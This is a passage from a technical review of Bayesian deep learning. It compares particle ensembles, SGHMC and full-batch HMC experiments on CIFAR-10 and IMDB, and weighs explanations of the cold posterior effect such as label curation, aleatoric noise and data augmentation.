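$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \epsilon \left( \nabla U(w_i) + \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{w_i} k(w_i, w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i, w_j)} \right)$$

The kernel $k$ is a similarity score that falls from 1 towards 0 as two members move apart. The fraction estimates how the density of members changes around $w_i$, and subtracting it moves $w_i$ towards regions with fewer members. With infinitely many members, the estimate becomes exact and the ensemble converges to the posterior. Stein variational gradient descent, an older related method, also averages the members' gradients of $U$, which can give misleading updates when the members are in different modes.

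Pushing the members' weights apart does not guarantee different predictions, because symmetries allow different weights to produce the same outputs. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also give a version in which the kernel compares the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs. This directly encourages the disagreement that matters for averaging, but only at the inputs in the batch.

Ensembles used in practice are far too small for the limit of infinitely many members to apply. Wild and colleagues placed 20 members on a toy loss with 2,000 minima, and 16 of them settled in a minimum that no other member reached. Repulsion and injected noise then moved them only slightly, so the result was nearly the same as an ordinary ensemble's. This explains why a method with a convergence theorem may be hard to distinguish from one without.

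A Bayesian deep ensemble trains several networks as usual, then adds the missing width by starting a sampling chain, such as SGHMC or pSMILE, from each of them. The chains begin in good regions and can run in parallel. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (Schlager, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) also reuses the curvature estimates that AdamW, a common variant of Adam, accumulates during training. These estimates set the scale of the sampler's moves for each weight, and shorten or remove the initial part of each chain that would otherwise be discarded.

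Such an ensemble can represent several modes, each with its own shape and correlations, which no other method here achieves with moderate compute. But like an ordinary ensemble, it can give the modes the wrong weights. If chains of equal length each stay in one mode, a mode's weight depends on how many random starts led to it rather than on its posterior probability. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence in networks of this size, but argue that the approach approximates the posterior better than the alternatives.

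Starting chains from an ensemble of good networks also shows whether sampling improves or worsens predictions. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) reports small gains over the starting ensemble with pSMILE on 30 tabular classification data sets. For an adaptive form of SGHMC, an extensive search found no settings that let the chains move without making predictions worse. The cause could be the sampler's errors, or it could be the posterior, if typical weights around a mode predict worse than the mode.

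## Does the untempered posterior predict worse than ordinary training?

Two experiments on nearly the same networks gave opposite answers. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues found that the untempered posterior ($T = 1$) predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues reported in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that it predicted better than a single network, and even better than an ensemble of 50. Both groups used a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and a CNN-LSTM, a text classifier with convolutional and recurrent layers, to sort IMDB film reviews into positive and negative.

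On the photographs, the posterior's accuracy at $T = 1$ was about the same in both experiments, 88.2% in the first and 89.6% in the second. The SGD network's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 83.4%, largely because the second experiment left out data augmentation, the random flips and shifts normally applied to training images. So the posterior went from being less accurate than SGD to more accurate mostly because SGD did worse. The film review results are harder to explain, since neither group augmented the reviews.

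### The posterior that lost to SGD

Wenzel and colleagues used SGHMC with cyclical step sizes and a preconditioner that gives each group of weights its own scale. On CIFAR-10 they ran it for 1,500 epochs (passes through the training set), with batches of 128 images and an initial learning rate of 0.1. They discarded the first 150 epochs and then kept one network from every 50-epoch cycle, which left 27 networks to average. On IMDB they ran it for 500 epochs in 25-epoch cycles, with batches of 32 reviews. The prior on each weight was a standard Gaussian.

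The SGD baseline on CIFAR-10 followed a public example from the Keras software library, with settings already tuned for good test results. After 200 epochs, this single network reached 92.22% test accuracy, or 778 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. The 27 networks sampled at $T = 1$ had the advantage of averaging, but together they reached only 88.2%, or about 1,180 mistakes, with an NLL of 0.358.

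Cooling reversed the result, with accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE all improving clearly once $T$ fell below 1/10. The gain persisted down to $T = 10^{-4}$, where the average still beat both the $T = 1$ average and the SGD network. Temperatures this low are large departures from Bayes' rule. On IMDB, $T = 1$ gave 81.95% accuracy and an NLL of 0.425, and the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2.

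The IMDB comparison slightly favors SGD. The SGD-trained network overfitted badly after the first ten epochs, so Wenzel and colleagues reported its best end-of-epoch test score, which nobody could select in practice without the test labels. The cold average's win over SGD is weak evidence for a Bayesian benefit, because it compares many networks with one. Wenzel and colleagues say that deep ensembles may be more practical. The result that needs explaining is that the posterior at $T = 1$ predicts worse than SGD.

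They also reviewed earlier papers and found that cooling was common. Among those that used minibatch samplers, Leimkuhler and colleagues (2019) set $T$ below $10^{-3}$, and Heek and Kalchbrenner used 1/5, which they justified roughly by data augmentation. Li and colleagues (2016) cooled to $1/\sqrt{n}$ because of a programming mistake. Zhang and colleagues inadvertently used $1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or about 0.0045, in the first version of a paper and added a study of temperature when they revised it.

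Variational papers had done the same by reducing the penalty for distance from the prior, some to between 1/2 and 1/10 of its proper weight and another to between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$. Several apparent successes of Bayesian deep learning had therefore used distributions other than the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which a Bayesian deep network performed well at $T = 1$.

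### Was the sampler at fault?

Minibatch noise can make a chain set to $T = 1$ behave as if it were hotter, so the poor predictions might have come from bad sampling. Wenzel and colleagues checked this with two quantities that work like thermometers. For a group of $d$ weights, and leaving out the preconditioner, they are

$$\hat T_{\text{kinetic}} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{d}, \qquad\qquad \hat T_{\text{config}} = \frac{w^\top \nabla U(w)}{d}$$

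Both readings should average $T$ if the chain samples correctly. For example, with a single weight and $U(w) = w^2/2$, the weight has variance $T$ at temperature $T$, so $w\,\nabla U(w) = w^2$ averages $T$. The kinetic reading also has a known spread. At $T = 1$, it should fall between about 0.89 and 1.12 in 99% of cases for a group of 1,000 weights.

With both refinements, 98.9% of the kinetic readings for the ResNet-20 fell inside their 99% intervals, and the configurational reading averaged 0.94. Without them, only 67.6% of the kinetic readings did, and 51 of 132 groups of weights were too hot. Better sampling also improved predictions. The ResNet-20's accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.2% and its NLL fell from 0.507 to 0.358, while the CNN-LSTM's accuracy rose from chance (50.0%) to 81.95%. A poor sampler can thus cause a large failure at $T = 1$ on its own, but correcting the errors that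 these readings detect did not close the gap to SGD.

Passing the test rules out gross overheating, but it doesn't show that the chain covers the posterior. A chain that never leaves one valley can give perfect values for both readings, and opposite errors within a group of weights can cancel.

To isolate the effect of the missing accept step, Wenzel and colleagues compared their sampler with HMC, using full gradients to remove minibatch noise. They used the synthetic data drawn from the prior, with 100 training points and networks of one to three hidden layers of ten units. HMC also predicted best at $T = 1$, and the two samplers' predictions were almost identical, with a divergence of about $10^{-5}$ for one hidden layer and $10^{-3}$ for two or three. This is convincing for networks with at most a few hundred weights, but less so for a ResNet-20, which has roughly a quarter of a million,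 because energy errors add up over the weights.

To test the effect of minibatch noise, Wenzel and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with batches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 images. The best temperature was below 1 every time, and the smallest batch, which has the most noise, gave the lowest NLL. The film reviews gave a similar result, but two groups read the plot differently. Wenzel and colleagues stress that the best temperature stays below 1 at every batch size. Izmailov and colleagues point out that with large batches the CNN-LSTM already does well at $T = 1$. Both can be right if performance changes little between the best temperature and $T = 1$.

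Wenzel and colleagues estimated that averaging infinitely many samples from the $T = 1$ posterior would give an NLL of 0.341 on CIFAR-10, still worse than that of the cooled posteriors. Their 27 networks may have been too few for such a varied posterior, so they extrapolated by fitting the curve $C_\infty + a_1/S + a_2/S^2$, which approximates the expected loss of an average over $S$ samples.

In a last test, the researchers checked whether sampling destroys the benefit of a good starting point. They trained a ResNet-20 with SGD, sampled from there for 500 epochs, and then switched back to SGD. The network recovered its original accuracy, so sampling had not moved it to a place from which SGD could no longer reach a good solution. This fits the suspicion that typical weights under the posterior predict worse than the solutions SGD finds nearby.

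### Prior variance and network size

If the sampler is accurate, the model must be wrong somewhere. Wenzel and colleagues tested the prior by drawing ResNet-20s from it and running the CIFAR-10 images through them. A typical draw put most of the probability on the same few classes for every image, which is unrealistic for photographs. They then varied the prior variance from 0.001 to 10. The best temperature was well below 1 at every value, and at 0.001 the predictions were poor at all temperatures. Changing the variance of the Gaussian prior therefore did not fix the problem, though a prior of another shape might.

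They also varied the amount of training data, because the prior counts only once and so matters most when there are few examples. With fewer CIFAR-10 images, the posterior at $T = 1$ got worse gradually, while the NLL of SGD rose steeply. With fewer film reviews, the posterior got worse by more than SGD did. They call these results inconclusive, which seems right. The CIFAR-10 result is what one would expect if averaging helps most when data are scarce.

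The test of network size bears most directly on scale. Wenzel and colleagues trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the optimal temperature fell both as they added layers at a fixed width of 128 units and as they widened the layers at a fixed depth of three. If that trend continued, the untempered posterior would fall further behind the cooled one in larger models. But these were small networks trained on one data set with a unit-variance prior, and I would not extrapolate from them to models thousands of times larger.

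### Sixty-one million passes through the data

Izmailov and colleagues removed most of the doubt about minibatch sampling by running HMC with gradients over the full training set, on 512 Google TPU chips. They trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images so that each chip could hold exactly 80.

They derived the HMC trajectory length from the prior. If the weights had a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the simulated particle would swing back and forth with period $2\pi\sigma$. After a quarter of a period, its position would depend only on its random starting momentum, so the new sample would be independent of the old one. With a prior variance of 1/5, $\sigma$ is 0.447 and a quarter period is 0.702. At a step size of $10^{-5}$, that takes 70,248 leapfrog steps, each with a gradient over all the training images.

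Using the width of the prior for this is reasonable even though the target is the posterior, because they found that most individual weights have a posterior standard deviation close to that of the prior. The data constrain combinations of weights but leave most single weights nearly as uncertain as before, so a wide range of weight values remains to average over.

They ran three chains. Each discarded its first 50 samples and kept the next 240, so the total cost was

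$$3 \times 290 \times 70{,}248 \approx 61 \text{ million}$$

passes through the data. Their SGD baseline took 500. For the price of the HMC run one could have trained about 122,000 single networks, or some 2,400 ensembles of 50. A single sample took roughly an hour on the cluster, which makes about twelve days per chain, and up to three chains could run at once. The film reviews needed 24,836 steps per sample and about 34 million passes in all. Izmailov and colleagues present this as a measuring instrument and say plainly that it is impractical for ordinary use.

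In a side experiment with short chains, leaving out HMC's accept step did little damage to predictions over a tenfold range of step sizes, but a great deal at a larger one. At a step size of $10^{-5}$, HMC would have accepted 72% of the moves, and the NLL was 0.331. At ten times that step size, it would have accepted only 22%, but the NLL rose only to 0.341. At fifty times the original step size, the NLL reached 0.895.

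### How the long chains scored

All methods in the second experiment used the same 40,960 training images, without augmentation and at $T = 1$. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, and two measures of how closely each method reproduces HMC's predictions. Agreement is the share of test images for which the method and HMC predict the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over test images, so 0 means identical predictions. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

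| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64 | 94.01 | 0.074 |
| Single SGD network | 83.44 | 85.48 | 0.190 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49 | 91.52 | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45 | 88.75 | 0.136 |
| SGLD | 89.32 | 91.54 | 0.110 |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps | 89.63 | 92.67 | 0.099 |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps and preconditioner | 87.46 | 90.96 | 0.111 |

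HMC also had the lowest NLL of the methods in the main comparison (SGD, the deep ensemble, SGLD and mean-field inference) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB. It had no clear lead on ECE. SGD had the worst ECE on both image datasets, and the other methods were close together. SGD was overconfident, as usual, while every other method was underconfident on CIFAR-10, where the deep ensemble and mean-field inference were the best calibrated.

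*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports 90.3% accuracy, an NLL of 0.320 and an ECE of 0.069 for HMC on the same architecture. If the ECE comes from underconfidence, some sharpening should reduce it, even for a posterior that is better than SGD on accuracy and NLL.

HMC is 6.2 percentage points more accurate than the single network. The deep ensemble gains 5.05 points by averaging networks that were not sampled from a posterior, so most of HMC's gain comes from averaging itself. A single HMC sample predicts worse than an SGD network. For some test images, successive samples gave the true class probabilities that swung between almost 0 and almost 1, and only their average was sensible.

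HMC's remaining advantage of about a point over the ensemble is more interesting, because Jensen's inequality doesn't explain it. But giving the baselines about 9,000 more training images was apparently enough to erase that advantage. In an earlier draft of *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, the baselines trained on all 50,000 images while HMC trained on 40,960, and the text describes SGLD and an ensemble of only ten networks as "on par with HMC" on all three metrics.

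Samplers that need less compute also came close to HMC. One SGLD chain took 10,000 passes and finished 0.3 points behind HMC, and cyclical SGHMC matched HMC. The sampler that Wenzel and colleagues used, in the last row, was about two points worse. It passed their temperature diagnostics, so a sampler can pass those diagnostics and still have errors that matter for prediction.

Izmailov and colleagues also tested networks with one hidden layer of 50 units on five small regression data sets, using 20 random splits of each set. HMC usually had lower error and NLL than SGD, SGLD and several approximate methods. The exception was the Boston housing data, where two of the approximations had slightly lower error.

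### Which cheap method resembles the posterior most?

Deep ensembles reproduced HMC's predictions better than mean-field inference did on both measures in the table, which is awkward for anyone who counts the mean-field method as Bayesian but not the ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues take this as support for the Bayesian reading of ensembles, and it is at least a good reason not to judge Bayesian neural networks by how mean-field versions perform. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's total variation was 0.115, slightly larger than SGLD's 0.110, although they write that it was smaller than that of SGLD or SGHMC.

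High agreement is limited evidence that an approximation is faithful to the posterior, because two classifiers that are both right about 89% of the time must agree on most images, however they were produced. Among the six approximations in the table, the order by agreement is exactly the order by accuracy, and total variation follows accuracy nearly as closely. Some of the apparent faithfulness to the posterior may therefore just reflect accuracy, and a deep ensemble is more accurate here than the mean-field network.

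*Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) compared ensembles of 50 networks with HMC on the same architecture. Ensembles that used dropout at prediction time matched HMC more accurately than a regular deep ensemble did. This makes sense if the ensemble finds several modes and dropout adds some of the variation around each mode that a regular ensemble misses.

### Film reviews at six temperatures

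Izmailov and colleagues tested for the cold posterior effect on the film reviews. They ran one HMC chain at each of six temperatures, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and kept 40 samples from each. Accuracy and NLL were best at $T = 1$, while ECE improved slightly with cooling. The posterior at $T = 1$ beat both the SGD network and a deep ensemble on all three scores. The ensemble had either 10 or 50 members; the caption and the text give different numbers.

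This contradicts the earlier IMDB result, and data augmentation cannot explain the difference. One possible reason is that the $T = 1$ score in the first experiment was unusually low. When Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' published code with its default settings, the CNN-LSTM reached 85.5% accuracy with a loss of 0.35 at $T = 1$, compared with the 81% and 0.45 they read off for the original result. A short HMC run of 80 samples did better still, with 86.6% and 0.311.

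The priors also differed. Wenzel and colleagues used a variance of 1 for the CNN-LSTM, while Izmailov and colleagues used about 1/40, tuned on validation data. Cooling a Gaussian prior narrows it, so the second experiment had already made part of the change that a cold posterior makes, without changing the likelihood. I doubt this fully explains the difference in results. In a separate test with short HMC chains, Izmailov and colleagues varied the prior variance on both CIFAR-10 and IMDB, and HMC at $T = 1$ beat SGD at every variance they tried. But neither group ran HMC on the IMDB reviews across temperatures with the original prior, which would have settled how much the prior mattered.

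The long HMC chains show that $T = 1$ beats the baselines on CIFAR-10. There is no HMC temperature sweep on that dataset, so we don't know whether a lower temperature would do better still.

### Had the chains converged?

The case for using HMC as a reference depends on whether its chains reached the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with a standard statistic called $\hat R$, which compares the variance of all chains pooled with the average variance within each chain. It is close to 1 if the chains agree. Suppose the predicted probability for one image has a variance of 0.01 within each of three long chains. Then $\hat R$ is about 1.05 if the chain averages are 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, and 13 if they are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

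For the predicted probabilities, 91% of the values on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB were below 1.1. For the weights, most values were small but some were very large, so the chains were clearly sampling different regions of weight space. Some of this is harmless, because two chains can sample copies of the same region with the hidden units reordered. Prediction is also the goal, and with a fixed amount of compute, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one long chain.

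Still, $\hat R$ can only compare regions that the chains have visited. If all three chains missed a region with much of the posterior mass, every value could still be 1.0. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which applies to any sampler. On CIFAR-10, the scores were also still rising slowly with longer burn-in, though the trend had nearly levelled off by 50 samples. I think that the predictions are probably close to those of the true posterior for these two networks, and that the evidence is better for the film reviews than for the photographs.

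The other limit is that the experiment used a ResNet-20, which is tiny by current standards. It would be hard to repeat on a large network because each sample takes 70,000 full gradients. Izmailov and colleagues did not vary network size, so their good result at $T = 1$ does not contradict the finding that the best temperature is lower for bigger networks.

### What differed on CIFAR-10

| | Wenzel and colleagues | Izmailov and colleagues |
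|---|---|---|
| Sampler | minibatch SGHMC, no accept step | full-gradient HMC with accept step |
| Training images | 50,000 | 40,960 |
| Augmentation | flips and shifted crops | none |
| Normalisation | batch | filter response |
| Prior variance | 1 | 1/5 |
| Networks averaged | 27 | 720 |
| Accuracy at $T = 1$ | 88.2% | 89.64% |
| Accuracy of one SGD network | 92.22% | 83.44% |

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the current minibatch. The output for one image then depends on which other images are in the batch, so the likelihood is no longer a product with one factor per image. Filter response normalisation avoids this by rescaling each image's signals separately. Data augmentation also undermines the likelihood, because the training data are no longer a fixed set.

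Wenzel and colleagues had suspected both. In an appendix they removed augmentation and switched to filter response normalisation, and the cold posterior effect almost disappeared. Accuracy was 87.8% at $T = 0.0193$ and 87.1% at $T = 1$, while the NLL was the same to within the error, at 0.393 and 0.392. They called the result slightly inconclusive and stressed that the best accuracy was still below $T = 1$. They also leaned on the CNN-LSTM, which uses neither technique and had shown the effect anyway. Izmailov and colleagues cite the same run as evidence that $T = 1$ is close to optimal. To find out which of the two changes mattered, they ran the original sampler on all four combinations:

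| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | NLL, $T=1$ | NLL, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.46% | 91.12% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.47% | 89.63% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.93% | 85.20% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.27% | 80.84% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helps a lot with augmentation and hurts without it, regardless of the type of normalisation. This is good evidence that augmentation drives the effect on CIFAR-10, but the table has only two temperatures, so it could miss an optimum between 0.1 and 1. The last row also differs from the appendix run by almost three points at $T = 1$, although the sampler and configuration are nominally the same, and Izmailov and colleagues don't explain why.

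The table also shows that augmentation does not make the posterior at $T = 1$ worse, but helps it much less than it helps the cooled posterior or SGD. With batch normalisation, augmentation adds half a point of accuracy at $T = 1$ and almost six points at $T = 0.1$.

Leaving out augmentation matters in practice because people who train image classifiers use it, and few of them would accept an SGD baseline of 83.44%. Cheng and colleagues also left it out of their 2026 comparison, for the same good reason, to keep the posterior clean. Their ensembles with repulsion between members often matched or beat SGD on CIFAR-10 and two easier image sets, and mostly did about as well at $T = 1$ as at lower temperatures. The two mean-field methods were the weakest overall, even at their best temperatures. This extends the result without augmentation to a ResNet-18, a much larger network, though with far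 rougher inference than HMC.

Normally trained networks, however, scored higher than HMC. One SGD network reached 92.22% in the first experiment, compared with 90.3% for HMC. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* trained a deep ensemble of the same architecture for 300 epochs per network with a stronger recipe, which appears to have included augmentation. The ensemble reached 94.4%, with an NLL of 0.174 against 0.320 for HMC and an ECE of 0.010 against 0.069. These comparisons are unfair to HMC, which had fewer images and no augmentation. But HMC could not simply have used augmentation, because random changes to the images make $U(w)$ and its gradient random, and Izmailov and colleagues left that problem to future work.

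## Do data augmentation and clean labels explain the cold posterior effect?

Cooling improved the ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 only with data augmentation, which suggests that the cause is the likelihood rather than the sampler. The ordinary likelihood treats each label as one random draw from the network's class probabilities, which may be wrong for image benchmarks in two ways. Curators discard images with doubtful labels, so the remaining labels are cleaner than random draws. Augmentation also creates many altered copies of each image with the same label, which the ordinary likelihood doesn't account for. If these errors make the likelihood too weak, lowering the temperature below 1 crudely corrects the model by strengthening the likelihood.

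### Images on which every labeller agreed

Laurence Aitchison's *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* develops the argument that clean labels explain the cold posterior effect. Alex Krizhevsky, who compiled CIFAR-10, told the student labellers that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out, and then checked every label himself. For ImageNet, a much larger dataset, several online workers had to agree on each label.

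In Aitchison's simplified version of this process, $S$ people label each image independently, and anyone who finds it ambiguous picks a label at random. The image enters the data set only if all $S$ labels agree. If each person chooses class $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, w)$, then

$$P(\text{all choose } y \mid x, w) = p(y \mid x, w)^S, \qquad P(\text{discard} \mid x, w) = 1 - \sum_y p(y \mid x, w)^S$$

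Suppose three labellers independently label an image "cat" or "dog", each choosing "cat" with the network's probability of 0.8. All three choose "cat" with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and "dog" with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Otherwise they disagree, with probability 0.480, and the image is discarded. If the image is kept, its label is "cat" with probability 0.512/0.520 = 0.985.

The likelihood has to include the probability that an image survives, because survival depends on the weights. The figure of 0.985 leaves this out, since it is conditional on survival. Suppose a rival weight setting gives the same image a cat probability of 0.5 instead of 0.8. The three labellers would then agree with probability 0.25 instead of 0.52, so the image's presence in the data is evidence against the rival, whatever the label. The probability of drawing the image, keeping it and labelling it $y$ is $p(x)\,p(y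 \mid x, w)^S$, and $p(x)$ does not depend on the weights. The likelihood is therefore 0.512, which is the ordinary likelihood to the power $S$, and someone who uses the ordinary likelihood has to set $T = 1/S$ to recover it. The ordinary likelihood favours the first setting over its rival by 1.6 to 1, and the corrected one by 4.1 to 1.

The rule $T = 1/S$ holds only roughly, because a complete likelihood also needs a factor for every discarded image, and nobody has those images. If the test images went through the same selection, the right prediction for the cat is 0.985, not the single-labeller value of 0.8 that people normally report.

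The effect of curation on the best temperature depends heavily on whether the test set is curated too. Aitchison simulated curation with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that makes accurate inference feasible on small problems. With four labellers, training on the retained points with the ordinary likelihood gave a best temperature of about 1, not 1/4, when the test score included the discarded points. The best temperature fell roughly as $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of labellers, only when the test set was also curated. A curated test set contains easy cases, on which more confident predictions score better.

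### Do real labels behave this way?

The most direct test used Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy images each classified by about 50 volunteers. Aitchison took 12,500 galaxies at random and another 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most, with the same class proportions. In each group, 2,500 images were used for training and 10,000 for testing. Cooling improved both the NLL and the error rate by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies and by about 20% on the random ones. Both groups were augmented with random rotations, so augmentation cannot explain the difference between them, but it could explain the 20% improvement on the random galaxies.

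A second test used CIFAR-10H, which provides about 50 new human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Aitchison trained on those images and tested on the 50,000 images normally used for training. Cooling helped a lot with one label per image but made little difference with all of them.

This result was close to guaranteed, because when 50 people agree, multiplying in all their labels raises the likelihood to the 50th power, just as tempering a single label to $T = 1/50$ does. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested whether the number of labellers sets the temperature. They drew smaller samples from the 50 labels and found that the effect appeared with five or fewer labels but not with ten or more. Giving artificially smoothed single labels 50 times their normal weight also helped to remove the effect,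 without labels from any more people. They read the code behind Aitchison's runs too, and found that it used augmentation. The CIFAR-10H results therefore show that a stronger likelihood removes the effect, but do little to explain why the ordinary likelihood was too weak.

Experiments with label noise give better evidence. As Aitchison corrupted more of the CIFAR-10 labels, cooling helped less, then not at all, and finally hurt performance. The images, network and augmentation stayed the same, so label quality must affect the best temperature. But this result would follow from any account in which cooling represents trust in the labels, whether or not the account assumes a committee of labellers.

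### How much label noise does the model expect?

*Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) argues more generally that cooling reduces the aleatoric uncertainty built into the model. If an image from a clean benchmark were labelled twice, the probability that the two labels differ should be close to zero. In a two-class example whose logits had a prior variance of 1,000, that probability was 2% at $T = 1$ and about 0.4% at $T = 0.01$.

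They then showed the effect in Gaussian process regression, where inference is exact. Lowering $T$ leaves the mean prediction unchanged and multiplies the predictive variance by $T$, which is the same as multiplying both the prior variance and the assumed noise variance by $T$. They generated 100 points with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and fitted them with three assumed values. The best temperature was 1 when the assumed value was the correct 0.1, below 1 when it was 1, and above 1 when it was 0.01. So overestimating the noise is enough to produce a cold posterior effect, even without sampling error.

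A regression model has a noise variance that one can simply lower. A softmax classifier has no such setting, and Kapoor and colleagues, in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, supply one through the Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over lists of class probabilities, with one parameter per class that acts like a count of past observations. The expected probability of a class is its count divided by the total. If every class starts with a count of 1, one observed label raises its own class to 2, so with $C$ classes the expected probability of the observed label is

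$$\frac{2}{C + 1} \;\text{ at } T = 1, \qquad\qquad \frac{1 + 1/T}{C + 1/T} \;\text{ after tempering}$$

For 100 classes, this probability is 2% at $T = 1$ and 50.5% at $T = 0.01$. Real networks can be far more confident than 2% on their training images, because all images share the same weights and the prior over class probabilities is not uniform. The calculation shows only how little a single label contributes.

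One can get the same 50.5% without tempering by starting every class at a count of $\alpha = 0.01$ instead of 1. Each training image then contributes

$$p(y \mid x, w) \prod_{c=1}^{C} p(c \mid x, w)^{\alpha - 1}$$

For $\alpha$ below 1, the product grows as any class probability approaches zero, so it favours weights that predict some class for the image with high confidence. Because the product does not involve the label, Kapoor and colleagues count it as part of a prior that depends on the training inputs, and the likelihood remains the usual softmax.

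In their experiments, Kapoor and colleagues replaced this expression with a Gaussian approximation, which is more numerically stable but turns classification into regression on the logits. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ordinary likelihood did best at $T = 10^{-3}$, while the modified model, with $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, did about equally well at all temperatures, including $T = 1$. This is the clearest case of a changed model removing the effect while augmentation stays on. However, $\alpha$ now has to be tuned instead of $T$. When they added label noise to CIFAR-10 and to Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the best values of both $\alpha$ and $T$ changed with the amount of noise.

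### What augmentation does to the likelihood

A minibatch sampler with augmentation draws a fresh random copy of each image at every step. Let $t_1, \dots, t_K$ be the possible alterations, such as flips and shifted crops, all equally likely. Averaged over the random choice, image $i$ contributes the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p(y_i \mid t_j(x_i), w)$$

Kapoor and colleagues show that, with small steps, the sampler targets the prior times $\prod_i \prod_j p(y_i \mid t_j(x_i), w)^{1/K}$. Variational inference with augmentation leads to the same product.

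This product is not a likelihood, because its values for the different labels do not add up to one. Suppose an image has two copies, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other. The product gives $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5} = 0.671$ for cat and $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.224$ for dog, a total of 0.894. The total would be 1 if the network made the same prediction for both copies. Because the total depends on the weights, it does not cancel from the posterior as a constant would.

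The exponent $1/K$ also means that the $K$ copies together count as one observation. That count is correct if the copies are identical, and $T = 1$ is then fine. If the copies were $K$ independent observations, this would be a warm posterior at temperature $K$, and setting $T = 1/K$ would correct it. Flipped and cropped photographs are somewhere between these two cases.

Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, argue that augmented copies of an image should not count as extra data at all. A person labelled the original photograph once, so the labels of its copies are not independent, however different the copies look. Rotating a photograph by arbitrary angles can also produce infinitely many copies, and counting each one would overwhelm any prior.

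They built two proper likelihoods instead. One averages the network's probabilities over the copies, which gives 0.70 for the cat above. The other averages the logits before the softmax, which is equivalent to dividing the invalid values by their total of 0.894 and gives 0.75. In one version of the experiment, they fixed eight alterations before training so they could compute the likelihood exactly. In the other, they drew eight new copies each time, which gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

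With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 300 sampled networks, cooling still helped in three of the four combinations. The exception was averaged logits with eight fixed altered copies, which gave the worst predictions. Averaged probabilities with fresh copies at $T = 0.001$ gave the best. Cooling also helped when probabilities were averaged over fixed copies, where the likelihood was exact, so an invalid likelihood cannot be the whole explanation for the cold posterior effect.

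However, both of their likelihoods count each photograph only once. The probabilities now sum to one, but the data may still be undercounted, so the experiment leaves open whether the likelihood is too weak.

The two groups draw opposite conclusions from this. Nabarro and colleagues argue that augmentation clearly improves predictions, so a model that includes it is probably closer to the truth, and the absence of the cold posterior effect without augmentation may be the artefact. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the data poorly, since nobody labels a photograph by considering all its crops and flips. That is fair, but by that standard the softmax likelihood without augmentation does not describe the data accurately either.

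### How much is an altered copy worth?

Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a case with an exact answer. The task is to estimate the mean of some numbers that have variance $s^2$ around it. Augmentation makes $K$ copies of each number by adding independent noise of variance $a^2$. Copies of the same number are correlated, and a correct posterior takes this into account. Someone who treats all copies as independent gets exactly the same posterior by tempering the likelihood at

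$$T^* = \frac{a^2 + K s^2}{a^2 + s^2}$$

With $s^2 = a^2 = 1$ and $K = 10$, $T^*$ is 5.5, so the ten copies are equivalent to 10/5.5 = 1.8 independent ones. Whether this posterior is warm or cold depends only on how one counts the data. Counting all $Kn$ copies makes it warm, the opposite of what experiments find. The usual code counts $n$ images instead, and on that scale the same posterior is cold, with a temperature of 5.5/10 = 0.55.

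The example illustrates the counting better than the benefit of augmentation. Ten noisy copies contain slightly less information about the mean than the original number, so in this case it would be better not to augment.

For regression, Bachmann and colleagues show that the errors on two copies of an input have correlation $\sigma_\epsilon^2 / (\sigma_\epsilon^2 + \mathrm{var}(\delta))$, where $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the label noise and $\delta$ is the change in the true function's output under augmentation. If the function is invariant to augmentation, the copies add no information and $T = 1$ on the usual scale is right. When the correlation is strictly between 0 and 1, no temperature matches the correct likelihood exactly, though a suitable one gets closer.

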